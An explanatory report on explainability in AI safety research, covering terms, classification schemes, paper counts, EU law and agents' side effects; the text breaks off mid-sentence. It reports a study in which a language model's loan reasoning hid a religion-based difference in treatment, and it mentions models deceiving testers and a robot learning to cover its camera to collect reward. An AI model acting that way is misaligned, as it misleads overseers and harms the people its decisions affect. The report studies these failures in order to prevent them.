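# Explainability as a part of AI safety research

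## What explaining an AI decision means

The aim of explainability is to make the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems understandable to people. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or behaves as it does. Researchers often call the field explainable AI, or XAI. It overlaps with AI safety research, the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that many laws and institutions assume a right to ask for the reasons behind a decision. A bank customer can ask why her credit limit is so low, and a soldier may have to account for his actions before a court-martial. People now use machine learning systems to help make decisions about credit, hiring and medical diagnosis, but the way engineers build these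 systems does not guarantee that anyone can explain the results.

### Learned numbers in place of written rules

An earlier generation of AI systems ran on rules that people wrote. Rudner and Toner give the example of a simplified autopilot that lifts the nose if it drops and rolls the plane slightly to the right if it banks left. When such a plane does something odd, an engineer can find which condition triggered which response.

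In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that searches for numbers, called parameters, that fit a set of examples. The trained model is those numbers plus the arithmetic that applies them to a new case. A small model of this sort can still be easy to read. Take a linear model that predicts a salary:

predicted salary = *a* × age + *b* × years of schooling + *c*

Training sets the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Because *a* applies only to age and *b* only to schooling, anyone can see how much an extra year of either adds to the prediction.

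Most leading AI systems use neural networks, which are much harder to read. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units ("neurons") joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. An input enters as numbers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Deployment is the use of the system in the real world. Training can produce patterns that no programmer put into the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image model's early layers can learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

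A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a computer's files, to pursue a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) says that agents, unlike chatbots, act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. An agent's bad decision can therefore do damage before anyone has read it.

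The designers of a neural network can record all its outputs without knowing the reasons for them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Rudner and Toner think the usual metaphor of a black box is not quite right, because researchers understand the mathematical operations and anyone with the model can print out its parameters. But they lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers to things people care about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

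More testing does not necessarily reveal why a model makes its decisions. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically but compute their outputs in radically different ways, one using features that hold up in new situations and the other using a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. A bank that has watched its loan model handle ten thousand applications knows which ones the model refused but not why, so it has little basis for predicting how the model will treat an unusual applicant.

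### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

The field has never agreed on its terms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate explainability from interpretability while others use the words interchangeably, and that these differences often come from the habits of particular disciplines. Rudner and Toner treat the two as synonyms. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reverses the last two, using "interpretability" for how and "explainability" for why.

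Other writers draw the distinction differently. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Chalmers distinguishes explainability, which serves ordinary people such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, from interpretability, which serves scientists who want to know how a model works. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) contrasts explainability, which concerns why a model generated a specific output, with transparency, which concerns the model's internals. Bengio and colleagues define "algorithmic transparency" broadly enough to include which parts of the input affected an output and what the system would have decided in other circumstances, both of which most authors would call explainability.

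Practitioners also disagree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia who work on language technology. Seven considered the terms interchangeable. Ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of the specific output. Explainability came across as the broader term, even among those who considered the two interchangeable.

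From here on, this report uses "explainability" for any method of making AI decisions understandable to people. "Interpretability" is the part of explainability that studies a model's internal workings. "Transparency", in a sense close to NIST's, means the availability of information about a system, such as what data went into it and who decided to deploy it.

Being transparent about a model is different from explaining its decisions. A bank could publish every weight in its loan model without helping a refused applicant understand the decision. It could also give her a usable reason without disclosing anything about the model's internals, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed this partly because companies want to protect trade secrets and a layperson could hardly reason about millions of interconnected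 variables.

### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves across all its inputs. In the salary model, the formula is a global explanation, and "the prediction for you is high mainly because you are 58" is a local one. A refused applicant usually wants a local explanation, but someone checking whether a bank discriminates needs something closer to a global one, because a single refusal seldom shows a pattern.

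A local explanation is easy to misread as a global one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose loan application is rejected by an automated system. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000. She works out that with a raise she could save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that being two years older will make no difference, and probably also that saving more than the suggested amount could not hurt. But the bank has told her only that the model would accept one hypothetical applicant similar to her, and a complicated model may well reject applicants who differ slightly from that one in any direction. She cannot tell from the explanation whether the bank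 uses such a model. Günther and colleagues want the provider to attach a card stating how far the advice holds and which changes in her circumstances could invalidate it, so that the bank is responsible for interpreting the explanation.

Explanations also differ in when they become available. Some models are readable by design, such as the autopilot's rules, the salary formula, or a short decision tree, and their computation is itself the explanation. With other models, people apply a separate method to the finished system to get an account of what it did, which researchers call a post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation. Researchers then have to establish whether that explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output.

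Some designs fall between inherently readable models and models that are explained after the fact. Barez and colleagues describe one, the concept bottleneck model, a neural network that must route its computation through a list of concepts people chose in advance. A person can then inspect or correct the concepts, but accuracy suffers if the list omits something that matters. In 2021, Rudner and Toner advised using simpler, inherently readable models whenever possible. That advice is easier to follow for a loan model with a few columns of data than for a general-purpose language model, where people mostly have to use after-the-fact methods.

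### One loan refusal, explained five ways

The same applicant, or someone else, could get quite different explanations of why she was refused. The counterfactual in the table below comes from Günther and colleagues, and the other entries are invented to match it.

| Kind of explanation | What it might look like for this refusal | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | Refuse if the balance is below $14,000 and income is below $60,000. | An auditor comparing the bank's policy with the law |
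| Feature attribution | Average score 0.60; balance −0.30, income −0.05, age +0.02; this applicant's score 0.27. | A developer looking for inputs that carry too much weight |
| Counterfactual | With $14,000 in the account instead of $4,000, the application would have succeeded. | The applicant |
| Chain of thought | "Savings are thin for a loan of this size, and one missed salary would mean default. Reject." | The loan officer who operates the system |
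| Reading of activations | While the network processed the application, its activations carried a clear signal for the applicant's religion. | A developer, or an auditor with access to the model |

Not every bank could produce all five kinds of explanation. The rule is available only if the bank built a readable model. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a counterfactual states the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Both are possible for almost any model because they can work from inputs and outputs alone. A chain of thought exists only if a language model handles the application. Reading activations requires access to the inside of the network, which a bank often lacks if it rents the model from an outside provider.

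The five can also lead to different conclusions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications. Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other. In its chain of thought, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the approval. It never cited religion as a reason. A loan officer who read only one of the texts would have found nothing wrong. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations, might have detected the religious affiliation. But as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe shows that information is present in a network, and showing that the network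 used it takes further experiments.

People in different roles need different explanations of an AI system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of opacity: developers cannot follow the computation, domain experts do not know what scientific reasoning, if any, lies behind it, and end users have no common-sense grasp of it. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. For example, a developer might learn a great deal from a chart of activations, but it would mean nothing to a credit specialist, let alone a loan applicant. NIST therefore recommends tailoring descriptions of a system to the reader's role, knowledge and skill.

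Wachter and colleagues list three aims for explaining a decision to the person it affects: to help them understand why it was made, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what would have to change for a better result next time. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right, under certain circumstances, to clear and meaningful explanations. The $14,000 counterfactual serves the third aim well, provided the model behaves as simply as the applicant imagines, but it does much less for the second. If her religion had tipped the decision, the statement about her savings could still be true, and it would give her no reason to complain.

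An operator, who runs or oversees the system day to day, has to decide within minutes whether to accept an output, so a short explanation of each case is more useful to them than a complete theory of the model. Developers have more time and usually full access, and they want to find and fix faults before deployment. Auditors, who may work inside the company or independently, formally review whether a system or an organisation meets a standard. An outside auditor with no access to the weights can use only explanations based on inputs and outputs, plus whatever the company chooses to share.

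## Where definitions of AI safety research put explainability

No official body defines AI safety research, so whether explainability research counts as part of it depends on whose definition is used. This is true even when the research supports efforts to prevent harm, such as an auditor's use of explanations to find a fault in a bank's loan model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that where the boundary is drawn affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts are heard in political debates about AI. It also affects how big the field looks, because explainability is a large topic and including it changes the count of safety papers considerably.

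The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks publications on several AI topics, including safety, in its Research Almanac. To count safety papers, ETO needed a definition of AI safety research. It found no authoritative one, so it wrote its own with subject experts and refined it over several rounds in which staff used it to label articles.

### ETO's definition, phrase by phrase

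ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" once people use them in the real world. Whether research qualifies depends more often on ETO's notes on each phrase than on the definition itself.

"AI systems" has the OECD's broad meaning of machines whose predictions, recommendations or decisions can influence their environment. This includes credit-scoring models as well as chatbots, and does not require a system to be powerful.

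"Focused on" means that safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. The subject must also bear "directly and proximately" on how deployed systems behave. For example, ETO says the definition probably includes an article with specific methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values, but not one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to its rivals. The definition probably also excludes work that makes AI more accurate or efficient in general, such as a new variant of the standard training algorithm, even though accuracy has some bearing on safety.

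Developers seldom write down everything a system is supposed to do, so ETO infers the "intended function". Without evidence to the contrary, it assumes that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as self-driving cars killing people or credit-scoring algorithms discriminating illegally by race. So if an explanation shows an auditor that an applicant's religion changed the outcome of a loan decision, she can call the result a failure even without a written rule against using religion.

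ETO uses "side effects" to mean effects that follow directly from the actions of a deployed system, so an article on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government would not count. This definition is looser than the formal measures researchers have built for agents, and it depends on intent. A bank wants its loan model to refuse applicants who could not repay, but refusing an applicant because of her religion is an adverse side effect.

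The phrase about real-world conditions is central to the definition. A system that performs well on its training data and in laboratory tests may not perform as well in a particular use, where the inputs and requirements can differ and some people may deliberately try to make it fail.

ETO then lists topics that the definition "ordinarily" includes. Explainability is on the list, along with robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions), alignment with human values and intentions, undesired bias, monitoring and control, testing in deployment environments, user training, and the design of human-machine interfaces. The topics ordinarily left out include theoretical arguments about what fairness means, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and the use of AI to address problems that exist independently of it, such as crime. ETO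 adds that articles are less likely to qualify if they base their case on benchmark gains or belong to public policy.

### A missing reason

ETO's entry for explainability says only "AI explainability" and gives no reason for including it. The reasoning below is a reconstruction from the rest of the definition.

Suppose a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays does very well in testing. The score does not show what the model relied on, which may be a mark stamped on images by the hospital that sees the sickest patients. Such a mark is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. The cue works on images from the same hospitals, but at a new hospital it disappears and the model starts to miss sick patients. More tests on the same images would not reveal the problem, but an explanation that pointed to the mark could, while there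 was still time to fix the model. On this account, explainability belongs to safety research because it can expose, before deployment, the difference between laboratory and real-world performance that concerns ETO.

The argument also requires that the explanation be faithful and that somebody notice the fault and act on it. If either condition fails, the link to safety becomes indirect, and ETO elsewhere treats indirect relevance as insufficient. A strict reading of "directly and proximately" would therefore include only some explainability papers, whereas the list includes the whole topic, with only the word "ordinarily" allowing for exceptions.

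ETO calls its definition "broad by design" and says it wanted to capture a wide variety of plausible ideas about AI safety. Explainability may be on the list simply because many people already think of it as safety research. But a separate brief on the growth of safety research gives some support to the idea that it was included because explanations help prevent harm. The brief comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose analysts helped ETO write the definition. It includes interpretability on the grounds that it helps people predict outcomes and, after a bad outcome, learn from it and hold someone accountable.

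### Judging research by its aim

Some definitions of AI safety research depend on a project's purpose. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey run by the research group AI Impacts, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents how much AI safety research society should do. They defined it as AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimise the potential risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. The definition excludes reductions in risk that more capable systems would bring anyway. Their first example is work that makes algorithms easier for humans to interpret "for the purpose of improving the safety and robustness of AI systems", without a focus on capabilities. Using the same technique on the same network could therefore count as safety research for one team but not for another, depending on their aims.

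In a small experiment within the survey, some respondents read a version of the definition with an extra example, about methods to identify and reduce bias. This made no significant difference to the answers. Across both versions, 70% of the 1,329 respondents thought that society should prioritise safety research more than it does. The exact boundary of the definition may therefore not matter much for a general question about priorities, though it matters more to someone who has to sort individual papers.

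Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define AI safety research by its aims, but more broadly. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias and privacy qualifies just as work on AI-enabled terrorism does. They defend this definition against two narrower views they find in the field. One is that AI safety concerns catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other is that it is a branch of safety engineering, defined by that discipline's methods.

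Harding and Kirk-Giannini include interpretability because researchers usually judge a model's safety by watching what it does, which may not be enough if the model can deceive its testers. Some notions of discrimination also depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions and cannot be checked from inputs and outputs alone. But they do not count all work on explanation as safety research. People may value transparency for its own sake when a machine makes important decisions about them. Research on recourse, which uses counterfactuals to help people understand and possibly challenge a decision, does not necessarily aim to reduce future harm, and it can be worthwhile without being safety research.

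Aims are hard to check because many researchers want both a more capable model and a safer one, and a sentence about safety is easy to add to an abstract. An aim is also weak evidence of results, since a project meant to reduce harm could fail, and a method developed out of curiosity might later help researchers find a dangerous fault.

### Judging it by topic, property or kind of system

Sorting research by topic avoids questions about motive. In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind divided technical safety into specification (giving a system the right objective), robustness, and assurance (being able to check and control what it does). They put interpretability under assurance. CSET drew on this scheme for a brief that tracks papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (ways for a system to learn what its objective should be). CSET presents these as three important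 areas, not a complete list. It limits "AI safety" to technical research, so a legal study of the right to an explanation would not count.

Explanation was not always so prominent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda, named five problems, and a lack of explanations was not among them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists the five as negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. It describes interpretability as one of the interventions that emerged from the agenda, so interpretability is a tool for dealing with the problems. That fits the reconstruction of ETO's reasoning better than the idea that an unexplained system is unsafe in itself.

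The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda updated in 2026, borrows its structure from engineering and places interpretability under verification, the task of showing that a system meets its specification. It divides interpretability into several entries, including "mechanistic interpretability", which covers how models work and represent concepts internally, and "explainability", which means attributing a model's behaviour to particular features of its input. Explainability in this sense is only a small part of interpretability. The 2025 edition says such attributions help to diagnose errors and decide who is accountable for failures, but calls the current tools "often unreliable". It presents mechanistic work as more promising, since it could contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably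 low, if it becomes thorough enough. Safety researchers study most of what is more broadly called explainability under another name, so a reader who adopts this narrow definition could wrongly conclude that they have little use for it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. The framework describes systems rather than categories of research, but the separation implies that research that makes a system easier to explain improves it in one respect and may not also make it safer. ETO, by contrast, assumes in its list that explainability and safety are connected.

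In *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 study of which harms AI research addresses, Silva and Oduro divide explainability by type of system and audience. They deliberately use a narrow definition of safety, taken from the risk policies of leading AI companies, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They count interpretability work as safety research if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the experiments use toy models. They place explanations for people affected by a decision under AI ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow models, such as one that reads X-rays, in a separate class for reliability and explainable AI.

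This division partly follows a social one. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their network of safety and ethics authors were within a single field. They nevertheless see the ethicists' interest in transparency and the safety researchers' interest in interpretability as two approaches to the same problem, that nobody can see how models reach their decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, likewise report a significant overlap on transparency across 3,555 papers from the two fields, although 95% of the papers did not engage with the tensions between the fields. Since both fields can claim explainability as part of their work, whether it counts as safety research depends more on the choice of definition than it does for most topics.

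### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not define safety research, but it requires explanations for more than one purpose. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those banks use to judge whether a person is creditworthy. Article 13 requires the company that supplies such a system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to give them instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. Under both articles, the purpose of understanding the system is to use it properly and catch its mistakes.

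Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the part the system played in it. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer, here the bank, must give the explanation, while the provider only has to supply the information the bank needs. The right does not extend to safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the electricity supply. Almost anyone would call a failure in one of those a safety failure, so Article 86 looks more like a guarantee of fair treatment than a safety measure.

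The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and changed these dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed by use, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

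Article 86 is in a different part of the Act. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and that only certain duties and categories of system got more time. A refused loan applicant in the EU therefore already has a right to an explanation, at least formally. It is uncertain how much she can do with that right, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to supply instructions do not apply until December 2027.

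### Four test cases

Four invented papers show where the definitions part company.

- The first presents an algorithm that computes feature attributions ten times as fast as earlier ones, and supports the claim with benchmark timings.
- An audit applies explanation methods to a hospital's X-ray model, to find out whether the model relies on spurious cues before doctors start to use it.
- A circuit study traces a circuit, a group of connected parts inside a network that together perform one task. The researchers use what they learn to raise a language model's test scores.
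- The last paper designs explanations that help refused loan applicants to appeal.

The verdicts in the table apply each definition's published wording. None of the organisations or researchers has ruled on these cases.

| Definition | Faster attribution algorithm | Audit of a medical model | Circuit study to raise performance | Explanations for appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Probably in | In | Probably out | Probably in |
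| Grace and colleagues | Out, unless its purpose is safety | In | Out | Unclear |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Depends on its aim | In | Out | Depends on its aim |
| DeepMind's scheme and CSET | In | In | In, by topic | In, if the work is technical |
| *The Singapore Consensus* | In, for general-purpose models | Right method, but outside its main scope | Out | Doubtful |
| NIST | Explainable, not safe | Both | Explainable at most | Explainable, not safe |
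| Silva and Oduro | Reliability class | Reliability or ethics class | In, if insight is the main result | Ethics class |

The medical audit comes closest to counting as AI safety research under every definition. It addresses a specific harm, undetected pneumonia, in an identifiable system, and gives people a chance to act before anyone gets hurt. Only definitions that restrict the kind of AI or the kind of harm would exclude it. *The Singapore Consensus* deals mainly with general-purpose systems, and Silva and Oduro limit safety to highly capable ones. Definitions limited to catastrophic risks would also exclude the audit.

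Definitions based on topic and definitions based on aim classify the circuit study differently. As interpretability research, it fits comfortably under assurance. But its purpose is a more capable model, which Grace and colleagues explicitly rule out, and *The Singapore Consensus* is limited to making AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". ETO's list would include the study as explainability, but its notes on general accuracy and benchmark gains count against it. The study should probably be excluded, since ETO requires safety to be the main subject. If a later team used the same circuit to find a dangerous fault, their paper would be safety research by most of these definitions, even if it contained less new science.

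ETO's wording is less clear about the faster algorithm. Its exclusion of efficiency work concerns AI systems in general, whereas this algorithm only speeds up explanations of them. But the paper's only evidence is benchmark results, which don't show that anyone will use the extra speed to prevent harm. A hospital, for example, might be able to produce an explanation for every scan instead of one in ten. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would want to know whether the researchers had such a use in mind.

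Explanations that help applicants appeal a bank's decisions raise the question of whether correcting an injustice counts as reducing harm. An appeal that only reverses one refusal helps one applicant and leaves the model unchanged. If the bank also studies successful appeals and repairs the model, the same explanations prevent later harm, and a paper about them has a much stronger claim to be safety research. The explanation method could be the same in both cases, so someone sorting papers by title and abstract could rarely tell what the bank would do with the appeals.

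### How the choice changes the count

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The total covers every topic on ETO's list, including explainability. ETO identified the articles with a classifier, so what the total measures depends on how ETO built that classifier.

Staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article concerns safety, mostly based on keywords but sometimes on other clues, such as the year of publication. It kept the rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set, meaning that at least 74% of the articles each rule marked as safety were about safety. ETO used these rules together to label a much larger set of articles and trained the final classifier on those rough labels, a technique called weak supervision. It then ran the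 classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. The 74% figure applies to individual rules, not to the finished classifier, but ETO says that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that its totals are estimates.

A system that learned from keywords will recognise a paper's topic more easily than its purpose. It would very likely count the faster attribution algorithm, and quite possibly the circuit study too if the abstract mentioned interpretability. ETO's count may therefore be broader than its definition. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the data also exclude unpublished research and articles without an English title or abstract, which removes much Chinese work.

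ETO's newer figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 articles with an American author. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all. The increase from 45,000 in the older release is not simply growth, because the database or the method has probably changed. American authors had a 30% share in the older release, or around 13,500 articles, so their count fell between the releases even though the newer figures show American output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024.

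Silva and Oduro, who used a much narrower definition, had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 761 papers (34.9%), even though they had put the explanation of narrow models in another class. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, was second with 422. An earlier 2026 classification of papers from three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, also kept explainable AI separate, and interpretability again came first, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers (28%).

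In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and the closely related work on monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The number of these papers still grew, from about 19 to more than 400, as safety papers of all kinds increased from 34 to 1,282. Research on attacking and constraining language models grew faster still.

Silva and Oduro's safety papers make up 3.1% of their collection, a larger share than ETO's 2%, even though their definition is far stricter. The difference must come largely from where and when they looked. They covered a few leading conferences in recent years, while ETO covered all AI research published in English since 2018.

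The definitions can be compared more fairly by applying them to the same papers. Silva and Oduro matched part of their collection with papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified. Roytburg and Miller had put 344 of the matched papers under explainability, which they count as part of safety. Silva and Oduro's scheme put only 19% of those 344 under safety, with 45% under reliability, 18% under ethics, and 18% under general machine learning, which has no safety or ethics focus. Some of the difference may be classification error, but when Silva and Oduro checked their class labels against those of a second language model, 95% matched, so most of it is probably due to the definitions.

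Aims proved harder to classify than topics. After the first sorting, Silva and Oduro's model rated how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, and discarded those where it was a side note. The second model agreed with 85% of these ratings. But because most papers passed, the two models would often have agreed by chance, and after Silva and Oduro corrected for this, the agreement was only moderate. They call this their weakest label, and the inclusion of a paper like the circuit study depends on it.

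Only 2% of the interpretability papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety research mention in their abstracts any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 22% of those on red-teaming. This measure excludes general references to catastrophic risk, so some of the other 98% may aim to reduce that kind of risk. But anyone applying Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test, which admits only papers that aim to reduce harm, would usually have to guess from the abstract whether an interpretability paper qualifies.

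## Adverse side effects, and explanations of what an agent will cause

An explanation can help people prevent an adverse side effect (unintended harm, in ETO's sense) only if it reveals the harm or its cause in time. Before an agent carries out a plan, the most direct explanation describes what the plan will cause, including effects nobody asked for.

### What counts as a side effect

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Its designers did not want that, but their objective covers only the box. An agent that optimises such an objective may do major damage to gain even a tiny advantage on its task.

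The designers could penalise broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed ways to penalise change in general, and found problems with them. A penalty on any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist changes that other people make. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly stopping can cause harm if the robot is carrying something heavy. A penalty on the robot's ability to influence its surroundings could encourage it to break the vase, because that removes the option of breaking it later. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned the problem into a small box-pushing puzzle for testing agents, most approaches at the time used the comparison with doing nothing.

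A more exact definition comes from planning, the branch of AI in which software searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change caused by carrying out a plan that the goal does not explicitly call for. In the simplest kind of planning problem, a state is a set of facts. Let *I* be the facts that are true at the start, *G* the facts that the goal requires, and *R* the facts that are true once the plan has run. The side effects are the facts in *R* that are in neither *I* nor *G*, together with the loss of any fact that is in *I* but not in *R*. If the plan breaks the vase while moving the box away from the door, the side effects include the loss of both "the vase is intact" and "the box is by the door", even though the goal was to move the box.

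This definition covers any change, harmful or not. To find the harmful changes, Klassen and colleagues ask whether a plan stops others from reaching their own goals. In their example, a truck that leaks oil drives to a factory through land where two animals live. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither can cross oil. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. If it cleans up some of the oil on the way, it blocks only one, although the raccoon has to find a new path to the fountain.

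An agent can also do harm by changing what others know or believe, even if it doesn't move or break anything that matters to them. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, extend the idea of side effects to such unintended changes. If the robot puts the vase safely in a cupboard, for example, the owner may still believe that it is on the floor.

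*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect that an agent's actions have in the real world in addition to the intended ones. This definition is closer to ETO's because it includes a value judgement. The paper describes such effects by seven properties, and most of the examples in the table come from it.

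| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A driverless car splashes pedestrians, or it fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals. |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken. |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles. |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs does so often in a house full of rugs. |
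| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips while pushing a box may or may not scratch the wall. |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch. |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Driverless cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move, whereas a robot that breaks a vase still delivers the box. |

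A robot may observe a scratch without having any information that scratches are unwelcome. A robot that breaks a vase while moving a box can still finish its task, but the damage is irreversible. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, side effects that don't interfere with the task are hard to identify at design time. A test that checks only whether the box arrived will miss them. Because nobody can undo the damage to the vase, an explanation would have to reveal it before the robot moves.

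### Where the cause lies

Whether an explanation can reveal a side effect depends on what causes it. The following sorting by cause is this report's own.

- A spurious cue: the X-ray model relies on a hospital's mark.
- An objective that omits something: the robot can predict that the vase will break, but nothing in its reward depends on the vase.
- An aim learned in training: the model has come to pursue something its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that earned reward whenever its camera showed no mess might learn to cover its camera.
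- A fact the system does not represent: the robot's model of the room contains no vase, or wrongly predicts that the vase will survive.

A spurious cue affects how the output responds to the input, so methods that examine inputs and outputs may find it. Learned aims may show up in a network's activations or in what a language model writes before it acts. If the objective omits something, a prediction of the plan's consequences can reveal the harm, provided the agent has made one or can make one.

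An explanation of a model can draw only on what the model contains and does, so it cannot show a harm that follows from a fact the model does not represent. If a model of a room leaves out a vase, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a plan made with that model will not mention the vase. Somebody who reads the plan may still know from their own knowledge of the room that the vase is on the route. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, see a use for such knowledge in software that offers several different plans. A user who knows about an effect missing from the model can pick a plan that avoids it, although comparing plans may take more effort than people can spare.

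Their paper lists six reasons people give a planning system an incomplete goal. Four are human failures. People may not realise that a side effect is possible, may misunderstand the terms in the model, may not know which terms it has, or may expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense. The other two are faults in the model, which may have no term for the side effect or may wrongly rule it out. An explanation of the plan's consequences could help with the human failures, but it would repeat the model's mistakes.

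An agent can also cause harm when its objective is sound. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the cars in Boston had a reasonable instruction not to run into obstacles. Developers later added the missing information that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving.

### Three ways to explain a plan

Most methods for explaining an agent's plans were developed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's policy determines which action it takes in each state. Its value estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total future reward it expects from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following its policy.

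People often want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. A contrastive explanation compares what the agent chose with the alternative that the questioner had in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed a method that works as follows:

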